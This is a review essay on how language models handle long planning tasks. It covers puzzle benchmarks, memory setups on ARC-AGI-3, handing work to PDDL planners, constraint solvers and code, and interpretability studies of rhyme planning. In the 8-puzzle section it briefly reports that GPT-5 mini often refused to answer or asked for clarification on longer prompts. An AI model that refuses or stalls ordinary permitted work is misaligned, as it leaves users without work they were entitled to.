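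Su and colleagues conclude that the models were following fixed patterns rather than reasoning about the position. As the puzzle grew, the models' choices differed more from those of both a perfect player and a player who moves at random. A model exploring widely would have looked more like the random player.

But their test also differs from MAKER in that the prompt contained no procedure for solving the puzzle and grew with every move because the history stayed in it. Either difference could account for much of the gap. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so the exact number of disks at which each model failed is uncertain.

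The position alone does not tell a player what to do next. Someone who has lost their place in the usual procedure can still find the best move by starting with the largest disk. If it is already on the goal peg, it can stay there, and the next disk down has the same goal. If not, all the smaller disks have to go to the spare peg first, so that peg becomes the goal for the next disk down. Repeating this for each disk gives it a goal peg, and the best move is to take the smallest disk that isn't on its goal peg and put it there. Suppose disks 3 and 1 are on the first peg and disk 2 is on the second. Disk 3 has to reach the third peg, so disks 1 and 2 both belong on the second. Disk 2 is already there, so the best move is to put disk 1 on top of it.

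This takes one check per disk, which is little work for a reasoning model. But a model that has memorised the standard solution can write it out in one answer without those checks, and a tool that interrupts after every move may make reciting it harder. Su and colleagues suggest this as a reason the one-answer version did better.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only a few moves at a time, but it still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Together with MAKER's success, this suggests that an accurate position helps mainly when the model also has a rule for choosing a move from it. Nobody appears to have tested the two changes separately, by giving some models the rule and others a prompt without the history.

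### What should an agent remember?

Agents that do ordinary office or programming tasks are in a similar position to Su and colleagues' models. The true state is in the files, inboxes and web pages they work on, and they can check it again at any time. But their prompts fill up with a record of everything they have done and seen.

Several benchmarks are meant to measure how much that record hurts performance. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), the task stays the same while the environment grows, for example by adding courses to a simulated university system, so any change in the score should come from the longer record. *AgentLongBench* (2026) builds its records from simulated puzzles in which an agent guesses and gets feedback. The replies are short in some versions and wordy in others. Both benchmarks also require exploration and deduction, so an agent can fail them without losing track of the state.

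*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents' performance drops sharply as tasks need longer series of dependent actions, but that the breaking point differs between domains. This is another reason to doubt that there is one number of steps at which agents stop working. The paper uses a language model to classify the failures in long records, after checking the model's judgments against those of experts.

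Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, varied what an agent remembers and how the prompt describes the current state. They tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of task, including a three-disk Tower of Hanoi and games where a character moves around a grid. The models' weights stayed the same, so any difference came from the prompt.

In one comparison, the agent saw either its full history or a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model rewrote after every step. Summaries generally improved results when they were accurate and a few words could capture what mattered. They did not save money, because writing each summary took another call that read the whole history.

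The team also compared plain sentences with structured records. For example, a prompt could describe in words that peg A has disks 2, 1 and 0 and the other pegs are empty, or it could give the same facts as a table of numbers. Plain sentences worked more reliably across models. Code-like records helped mainly models that were already good with code.

Text maps helped too, but mostly when the model drew them itself. Wong and colleagues attribute the benefit to the step-by-step work of drawing the map rather than to the information in it. Similarly, models in *Computation, Not Memory* kept better track of files when they reasoned about the actual events. In Wong and colleagues' study, models remained unreliable on long tasks even with the best formats. The study's Hanoi test is weak evidence about long sequences, since three disks take only seven moves.

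### Two ways to remember a game

For comparison, much stronger models have been tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with people.

ARC Prize runs models in two setups, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines by what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted setup, called Provider Adapter, it keeps its earlier reasoning between requests, and the software condenses older parts of a long conversation instead of dropping them.

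OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on these games, as TecStudio reported in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so only in the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

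More detailed figures are available for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, from September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Keeps only its notes | Keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
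| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting hardly mattered when the model kept its reasoning. When it had only its notes, more effort usually helped, perhaps because it had to work out parts of the game again before each action. Keeping the reasoning also cost less. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,300 with the reasoning kept and $26,100 without it.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard setup and 38.3% in OpenAI's setup. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute the lower score to two features of the standard setup. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation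 passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing its model at its best, and it published no separate scores for the two changes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific features keeps comparisons fair. It began to report both scores with Astra.

These results seem to contradict MAKER, which worked by discarding everything except the current position, but the tasks differ in what the state includes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player needs only the rules, the position and the previous move. In an unfamiliar game, the screen shows where things are, but the state also includes what the player has learned about how they behave. Without that knowledge, the player can't tell what the next action will do.

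A model can write some of this knowledge down. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. ARC Prize describes the notes as more precise than those of other models. But GPT-6 Astra scored far lower with its notes alone, so the notes evidently left out things it needed.

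More extensive notes may do better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The files remain available when the conversation gets too long and a new one begins. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder credits many design choices for that result, so we can't tell from the score how much the files contributed.

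## When does handing the work to a solver or to code succeed?

MAKER kept the state outside the model, but the model still chose every move. A program can also choose the moves, which helps a lot when a model fails because it can't find them or carry out a long calculation. It helps much less when the model has misread the problem, because the program then solves the wrong problem.

A model can hand off the work in three ways. It can call a solver already built for the puzzle, describe the problem in a formal language for a general planner, or write and run its own program.

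### Calling a ready-made solver

A ready-made solver contains the rules of the puzzle. The model converts the current position into the solver's input format, calls the solver, and applies the moves it returns. In *CubeBench*, all three models tested went from solving none of the long text tasks to solving all of them when they had a cube solver that accepted the simulator's own string.

Fan and Yuan (2025), in *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence*, tested this approach with a robot arm and a real cube. One model reads the stickers from camera images, a conventional program computes a solution of about 20 moves, and a language model writes the code that controls the arm. The system solved the cube in 79% of attempts. A cube solver doesn't fail on a correctly described cube, so most failures probably came from reading the cube, writing the control code or moving the arm.

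### Describing the problem to a general planner

A general planner can solve many kinds of puzzle because it reads the rules along with the problem. Most planners use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a task into two files, as *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The domain file lists the possible actions and what each one requires and changes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

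The standard example is Blocksworld, a version of the block puzzle in Apple's study. A hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. According to the rules in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), it can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block that has something on top. Suppose that blocks a and b are on the table, c is on top of a, and the goal is to have a on b. The problem file looks like this:

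```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on-table a) (on-table b) (on c a)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (on a b)))
```

The planner returns four actions: unstack c from a, put c down, pick up a, and stack a on b.

A model's mistakes in this file can be easy or hard to notice. If the model leaves out `(clear c)`, the hand can't lift c, and the planner reports that there is no plan. If the model writes the goal as `(on b a)`, the planner returns a valid four-action plan that puts b on a. The planner can't detect the second mistake because its input doesn't include the original request.

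In *LLM+P* (2023), an early system of this kind, a language model translated a problem description into PDDL, a planner solved the problem, and the model translated the plan back into ordinary language. The system found the best possible plan for most of a set of robot planning problems, while language models alone usually failed to produce even a workable one.

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and co-authors proposed a different division of labour, called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, outside programs check it, and the model tries again if it fails. The checkers catch wrong plans but don't search for right ones, so the moves still come from the model. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, cite results for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, solved 10 to 12% of the puzzles alone and about 43% with LLM-Modulo.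 (Monti and colleagues use the same name for their own system, in which a planner finds the moves.)

### Scores with and without a planner

PlanBench (Valmeekam et al., 2023) turns PDDL problems into English. Its tasks include Blocksworld and a delivery puzzle called Logistics. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but renames the objects and relations, so a model can't rely on knowing what "on the table" means (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). In 2023 the best models solved fewer than 3% of standard planning problems, according to a figure cited in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026).

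Scores are now much higher. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system in which a model writes both PDDL files, a planner solves them, and further calls to the model repair the files for up to four rounds. They compared it with the same models answering alone. These are the percentages of PlanBench problems solved by two models from before the second half of 2026:

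| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's scores but made no difference to Gemini's. However, GPT-5.4's scores without it are suspiciously low. GPT-5.4 averaged 28% alone, while GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 77% on the same four tasks. A low reasoning setting would explain the gap.

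PlanBench is also now too easy to show a difference between the best models and planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and take at most 16 steps. The researchers generated 360 harder problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. They gave models the PDDL files but no tools, and gave planners 30 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, the best planner solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205.

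Replacing every name with a random string makes no difference to a planner, but it reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's total to 231 and GPT-5's to 152. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified Sokoban and Blocksworld from their structure alone. It never identified four of the other domains, yet it lost only seven problems across them.

### Writing and running a program

A model can also write its own solver. In *CubeBench*, agents often failed at this step because their searches were too small or their tables of sticker positions were wrong. This approach works much better when the program is short and the model has an exact description of what to compute.

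Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a game to test this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike a model's training data.) The game has 12 switches and a hidden list of rules. Each rule names three switches and fires when all three are on. Each example shows which rules are active, which switches are on, and a single output, which is 1 if an odd number of active rules fire and 0 otherwise.

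At each step the model sees the earlier rules and 32 new examples, and must name the next rule. The new rule is active in every example, each earlier rule is active at random, and later rules are inactive. There are 220 possible rules, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

A smaller version shows why the model needs the earlier rules. Suppose there are five switches and each rule names two. Rule 1 is {1, 2}, rule 2 is {3, 4}, and the model has to find rule 3 from these examples:

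| Earlier rules active | Switches on | Output | Earlier rules that fire | Did rule 3 fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 0 | rule 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 1 | none | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | rule 1 | no |

In the first example, rule 1 fired. The output is 0, so an even number of rules fired, and rule 3 must have fired too. Rule 3 also fired in the second example. Only switches 2 and 5 are on in both, so rule 3 is {2, 5}.

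Someone who ignored the earlier rules would assume that an output of 1 means rule 3 fired. The second and third examples share switches 2 and 3, so that person would answer {2, 3}, which fits all three outputs but is wrong.

A solver therefore needs the earlier rules to interpret the examples, because without them each output soon looks random. In the full game, if one earlier rule is active, a solver that knows none of them can beat chance by 4.5 percentage points when judging from one example whether the new rule fired. With two active, its advantage falls to 0.4 points. In principle, a solver could still find patterns across all 32 examples, but Koplow and colleagues simulated solvers with only part of the information, and none succeeded once there were 31 or more earlier rules.

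### Results with and without code

Koplow and colleagues first tested four small Qwen3 models from 2025, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 3,000 puzzles with up to 31 earlier rules. Without code, the smallest non-reasoning model did no better than guessing even on the easiest puzzles. The others did better on these but fell towards chance as the list of rules grew.

The models could then write and run code for up to ten rounds. The 30-billion-parameter reasoning model became nearly perfect on the longer lists, and the 4-billion-parameter one stayed accurate. The non-reasoning models also improved, but their accuracy still fell as the lists got longer.

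Koplow and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, at high reasoning effort:

| Earlier rules | Sol alone | Sol with code | Opus alone | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors ended four of Sol's 50 attempts with code on the longest lists.)

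Koplow and colleagues call the number of earlier rules "depth", but the game has little in common with a deeply scrambled cube. The model starts each step with a correct list of rules, so mistakes can't carry over from earlier steps, and it can check the rules in any order. Adding rules only increases the number of checks. With half of the earlier rules active on average, the 32 examples require about 240 checks for 15 rules, 2,000 for 127 rules, and 4,100 for 255 rules.

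A small error rate in that work could explain most of Opus's collapse. If a model got one check in 500 wrong and failed whenever it made a mistake, it would succeed 62% of the time with 15 rules, about 2% with 127 and almost never with 255. This is a rough estimate, since 32 examples contain more information than the model needs and some mistakes are harmless. Sol's accuracy fell more steeply than a constant error rate would predict.

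A follow-up experiment shows that the benefit comes from running the program. Two small reasoning models first solved a step with code. They then got examples for the next step and could still see the whole earlier conversation, including the working program and its output, but could no longer run anything. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help.

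Being able to run code didn't always increase token use. With 31 earlier rules, the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens when they could run code, and the largest increase in any model was about 35%.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*, a plain-language account of the study, Galanti (2026) acknowledges that such a narrow game can't show how often the same collapse occurs in messier tasks. A program with only a few nested loops solves the game, so the model can identify the right computation and fails only in carrying it out, whereas few real tasks separate those two steps so clearly.

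### Recurrent models that learn to use tools

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) showed in *To Infinity and Beyond* that fixed memory limits recurrent networks less if they learn to use a tool. They gave several kinds of network a simple memory tool that could place a pointer on the text, move it one token left or right, and read the token there. To add two numbers, a network reads one digit from each, writes a digit of the sum, keeps the carry in its own memory and moves the pointers.

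After training on worked examples with numbers of up to five digits, Mamba and an LSTM could add 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers trained the same way couldn't handle numbers much longer than those in training.

Malach and colleagues proved that networks with a fixed-size memory must fail on long enough problems if they can call a tool only once. The tool's output has to fit into that memory before the network writes its answer, and a long problem has more possible answers than the memory has states. Malach and colleagues also proved that repeated calls remove this limit, given suitable training examples.

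The Tower of Hanoi was harder. After training on puzzles with up to eight disks, the best of ten Mamba networks solved 49% of 12-disk puzzles, and none of the other networks solved puzzles with more than eight. A 12-disk solution is about 16 times as long as an eight-disk one, and the memory tool doesn't choose moves, so the network still had to carry out the whole procedure itself.

### Valid descriptions of the wrong problem

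A planner can be of little help when the model misreads the problem, as a test with Sokoban shows. Monti and colleagues reduced the game to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between. The solution is to keep moving in one direction, so the only difficulty is counting the squares. They gave GPT-5 mini a planner and a correct domain file, and the model had to write the problem file.

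The planner improved the results only slightly. Syntax errors were rare, with seven in 320 trials. The more important failures were valid files that described a corridor of the wrong length. The planner solved these correctly and returned plans that stopped before the box reached the goal. Counting the characters in a map takes one line of code, so a model that could run a program would probably have done better on these puzzles than one with a planner.

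Some models could not use the planner. Monti and colleagues also tried DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and saw models write incoherent problem files, struggle to call the tools, or keep calling them after they should have stopped.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tried to catch such mistakes automatically. Their system accepts a problem file only if it parses, uses the domain's vocabulary correctly, leads to a valid plan and, as judged by a language model, matches the original description. If a check fails, the model gets up to two more attempts with feedback.

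Files often passed all of these checks but still differed from the reference version, both with the small model used in the main experiment and with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of those files may have been reasonable alternatives. But in the main experiment the same model wrote the files and judged whether they matched the description, so if it misread the description while writing a file, it could easily repeat the mistake when judging it.

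Language models are also unreliable at grading finished plans. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers three times, and the score on one task varied by as much as 12 percentage points. Where a simulator exists, running the plan in it is a much better test.

### Choosing the formal language

The choice of formal language can greatly change results on the same problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested models on schedules in which some tasks can overlap and others have to wait, in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*. The models either wrote the schedule themselves, described the problem in PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL that includes time, or described it for CP-SAT, a general constraint solver.

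As the schedules grew from 5 to 100 tasks, the average accuracy of two models working alone, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 96% to 5%. With PDDL2.1, their accuracy fell from 13% to zero. With CP-SAT, it averaged 94% and was still 83% at 100 tasks.

Models did surprisingly badly with PDDL2.1, even though it was designed for planning. Suppose that chopping onions takes five minutes and has to finish before frying starts. For a constraint solver, the model only has to write one line saying that frying starts at least five minutes after chopping starts. In PDDL2.1, it has to invent a fact such as "onions chopped", make one action produce it and another require it, and include every finished task in the goal. The models' PDDL2.1 files contained only about 10% of the required dependencies and 1% of the goals.

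A problem can also change after the model has described it. When new tasks or constraints arrived partway through a schedule, CP-SAT's accuracy fell to 46%. It recovered to 85% when the model changed only the affected constraints in its description.

Even a fixed format costs something, as it did when models had to rewrite the Rubik's cube in the solver's notation.

### Deciding when to hand over

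Models don't reliably indicate when they can't solve a problem. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems several times, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time. It solved 27 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced, although the renaming didn't change the shortest solutions. The model never declined to answer.

The team also tested rules for sending each problem to either Qwen or a planner. Using rules based only on a problem's structure, the system solved 23 to 73% of problems. After the researchers calibrated the rules with 140 of Qwen's past results, the best one reached 99 to 100%. But the planner alone solved every problem in this test, so a rule could do well by sending it almost all of them. The best rule must have done this on Logistics, where Qwen hardly ever succeeded.

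Using a planner can lower a model's success rate when the model doesn't need one. On the longest Sokoban corridors, La Malfa and colleagues found that their planning system raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from about 13% to 34% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. Gemini was evidently better at writing the moves than at describing the corridor.

When a program can check plans, a system can run both a language model and a planner and keep any valid plan, instead of choosing one in advance. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich-making problems and the best planner solved 23, while the planner solved 31 of the 45 planetary rover problems and Gemini solved 16. A system that ran both would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, compared with 245 for Gemini alone. It would need much more computing power than the planner, which runs on a single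 processor core.

### Problems that no solver fits

Even when the rules are exact, a solver may run out of time. The best planner in those tests failed to solve 126 of the 360 problems within its half-hour limit.

Some problems suit a different kind of solver from the one provided. In Google's Natural Plan benchmark, models schedule meetings or trips around a list of constraints, such as the days on which flights run. These problems mostly require finding a schedule that meets all the constraints, not a series of moves. La Malfa and colleagues' planning system hardly changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on them. A constraint solver might have done better, as it did on Zhang and colleagues' schedules.

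Some requests are too vague to formalise, and a solver can't determine which meaning the user intended. On Natural Plan's trip-planning questions, GPT-5.4 scored 5% alone and 3% with the planner, while Gemini scored 98% with or without it. La Malfa and colleagues attribute low scores on this task partly to the answer key, which counts a travel day as a day in both cities. OpenAI's GPT-5 models counted it only for the city of departure.

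A solver also needs the rules as input. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent must discover the rules before it can use a planner, and discovering them is much of the task.

### Whose success is it?

If a solver finds the moves, a high score is poor evidence that the model could have found them itself. Koplow and colleagues' follow-up experiment supports this, because the small models went back to guessing when they couldn't run their code, even with a correct program available.

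The usual reply is that choosing and using the right tool is also a skill. Models differ in how well they describe a problem, recover from an error message and recognise that a plan can't be right, and those differences matter to anyone who relies on the models.

Both arguments are right, and how much credit the model deserves depends on what it contributed. With the cube solver that accepted the simulator's string, the model only had to pass it on and apply the answer. In Koplow and colleagues' game, the model had to work out a method for solving the problem and write it down correctly, and the computer only carried it out.

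Models can also score about the same with tools but very differently without them. With a planner, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both averaged about 98% on PlanBench, so someone building a system around that planner could use either. Without it, Gemini still averaged 98%, while GPT-5.4 solved fewer than 30% of the problems.

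## What do the failures show about planning inside a model's own reasoning?

No agent in *CubeBench* solved a long task until it had a solver. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between agents with and without a solver as the amount of planning the models lacked, writing that it "reveals the agent's intrinsic planning capability".

The gap in accuracy with and without a solver doesn't show whether a model can plan, because a solver does several jobs at once and the gap doesn't show which ones the model couldn't do. Better evidence comes from tests that remove one difficulty at a time and from studies that look for plans in a model's activations. They suggest that the models of 2025 searched only a few moves ahead. At least one model from 2026 searches much further when it can write out its reasoning, but models still look only a few steps ahead before they write anything.

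### What the solver gap measures

Every model scored zero on the long cube tasks without a solver, so the gap between scores with and without a solver equals the score with one. On the text tasks, this gap was smaller when the models had to rewrite the cube in the solver's notation than when the solver accepted the original string, although the models' planning had not changed.

When the models could see only a corner of the cube, all three scored zero with and without a solver, so the gap between the two scores was also zero. A zero gap here doesn't show that the models could plan, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much planning ability they lack.

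Even without a solver, the agent could run code, and GPT-5 did most of its searching in programs rather than in its own reasoning. The experiment therefore compares a well-built search program with the programs that agents managed to write in 20 rounds. A good program needs an efficient search and a correct table of where each turn moves every sticker, and the solver supplies both.

Guo and colleagues compared a solver with written reasoning alone, but their solver also tracked the state and determined when to stop, so the difference between the two reflects several abilities as well.

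GPT-5's score of zero may partly reflect its choice of method. In the runs that Gao and colleagues print, it searched for a short solution, although the task also accepted the long ones that the beginner's method gives. A perfect score from the beginner's method wouldn't have shown deep planning either.

### The 8-puzzle without code

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Charles Schepanowski and Charles Ling, November 2025) tests models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three frame of sliding tiles, without letting them run code. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest need 31 moves. A computer can search all of them in moments, but a model that writes out its search as text has to choose which ones to explore.

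They gave the same 50 random puzzles, ten from each of five difficulty bands, to OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Each answer could take up to 30 minutes and 64,000 tokens.

The first of three prompts gave only the rules and asked for a bare list of tiles to move. The second added three solved examples, with the board written out after every move. The third worked through the same examples as a search, using the total distance of the tiles from their goal positions to choose between moves.

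GPT-5 solved about 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with the solved examples and 30% with the search examples. GPT-5 mini also solved about 8% with the rules alone but did worse with the longer prompts, often refusing to answer or asking for clarification. Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama none. An attempt ended at the first illegal move or the first return to an earlier board. The second rule is harsh, because a sequence of moves can return to an earlier board and still solve the puzzle.

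Gemini mostly failed by making illegal moves, and one transcript shows how. The model had reached a board with 1 and 2 in the wrong order in the top row. After eight legal moves, its text and the real board no longer matched (the underscore marks the empty square):

```
Gemini's text     Real board
_ 1 3             2 1 3
2 4 7             _ 4 7
6 5 8             6 5 8
```

Gemini had moved tile 2 down in its text but left that move out of its list, so the next move on the list, sliding 1 left, was illegal. When the researchers restarted it from the real board, Gemini included the missing move. It then slid 2 diagonally into the top row, which the rules forbid. It had made the same diagonal slide in its first attempt.

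Gemini's illegal slide was a failure of state tracking, but it also skipped the hard part of completing a row. Putting two swapped tiles in order is hard because the player has to move other tiles out of the way first. A model that can't find a route can write the same text as one that loses track of the board, so even a full transcript isn't always enough to tell the two failures apart.

Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, continuing from the last valid board. GPT-5, with the search examples, rose from 30% to 68% when the prompt also described its mistake and gave the length of the shortest solution. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 76% of the time, so the retries alone could explain the rise. Gemini and GPT-5 mini reached at most 18%, and both did so by retrying without feedback.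 On average, GPT-5 used 75,000 tokens and 24 minutes per solved puzzle and made 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

### When a program lists the legal moves

If losing track of the board were the only problem, a program that tracked it should fix most failures. In the last experiment, a program showed the model the current board, the legal moves and its previous move. The model chose a move by replying with one number, the program made that move, and a new call began. This continued for up to 50 moves.

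None of the four models solved any puzzles. GPT-5 returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5 mini usually kept going until it ran out of moves. On average, it made about 47 legal moves, which brought the tiles a total of only about six squares closer to their places.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models can't plan even when they no longer have to track the state. But GPT-5 had solved 15 of the same 50 puzzles without this help, so the new setup must also have removed something useful. Each call received only the board and the previous move. If GPT-5 found a complete solution in one call, it could pass on only the first move, and the next call had to solve the puzzle again.

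The rules also made mistakes hard to repair. Every slide in the 8-puzzle brings the board exactly one move closer to the solution or one move further away. After a bad slide, the best move is often to undo it, but the prompt prohibited this, and returning to an earlier board ended the run. A model that chose a good slide 80% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of completing a 21-move solution without a bad one. At 90%, the chance would be about 11%.

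The team sees the loops as a sign that models ignore instructions. That is fair for short loops, which involve undoing a move. Otherwise, the quickest way back to an earlier board takes 12 moves, with the empty square going three times around a block of four. But a model that saw only its last move could not recognise a board from 12 moves earlier.

The zeros show that the models were poor at picking a good move from a correct board. MAKER succeeded on the Tower of Hanoi in nearly the same format, but it had a rule that determined each move, while the 8-puzzle models had to search for a good move.

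### Long chains of easy steps

*LongCoT* (Motwani and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each is short to state, but solving it takes tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The steps depend on one another, though a leading model can manage each of them separately. When the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Both models date from late 2025, and scores for later models on the full set don't appear to be public.

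Motwani and colleagues infer that the failures come from the length of the reasoning, since the steps are easy. But a model that got 97.7% of steps right would solve only about 10% of 100-step problems, because small errors compound. Such errors could explain the low scores without a separate weakness in planning, although the scores don't rule one out.

An experiment with a smaller and easier set of 500 problems, LongCoT-mini, shows how much the method matters. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, let GPT-5.2 write code and hand parts of a problem to further calls of the same model. These are the percentages it solved:

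| Setup | All | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With code and further calls | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |

The tools helped most in chess and logic, where a program can act as a solver. In maths and computer science they made the model much worse, because it often tried to check every possibility until its program crashed or ran out of time. When it did divide a problem into parts, it rarely checked the answers that came back.

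Zhang and Khattab then had another AI system, Claude Code, read the records of these runs and write advice, such as not to use brute force. With that advice, the total rose to 65.6%. GPT-5.2 could evidently carry out a better method, so part of the original failure was a poor choice of method. The gain may be somewhat inflated, though, because the advice came from the model's failures on the same problems it was then tested on.

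Similar advice didn't help GPT-5.2 when it had to reason in text alone, and generally lowered its score. Zhang and Khattab explain that the model then knew how to divide the problem but had trouble keeping track of the parts. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a model can have a workable plan but be unable to carry it out.

Monti and colleagues found something similar on a task that requires almost no planning. In their straight Sokoban corridors, the models' success declined consistently once a solution took more than 25 moves.

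### Choosing a rhyme in advance

All of these tests measure what models write. Researchers can also look for plans in a model's activations. Poetry is a convenient place to start because a rhyming word has to fit a line that the model has not yet written.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended with "like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote that line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns in the activations that stand for those concepts) were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this kind of planning with improvising, where a model writes one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

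The suppression matters because information can be present in the activations without affecting the text. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. At the end of the first line, the probes could detect information about the coming rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui changed the activations at that point, only Gemma-3-27B's rhyme changed noticeably. The other models kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with, which doesn't require a plan.

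*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, reporting implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its test for planning requires that an early representation of the goal affect the final word and that the words in between make that ending more likely. Ma and Rui looked for the cause only at the end of the line, so some of the disagreement may be about where a plan forms.

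Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a similar definition of planning on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". In the models that planned, features for the coming noun caused the right article, and this ability grew with model size. In couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

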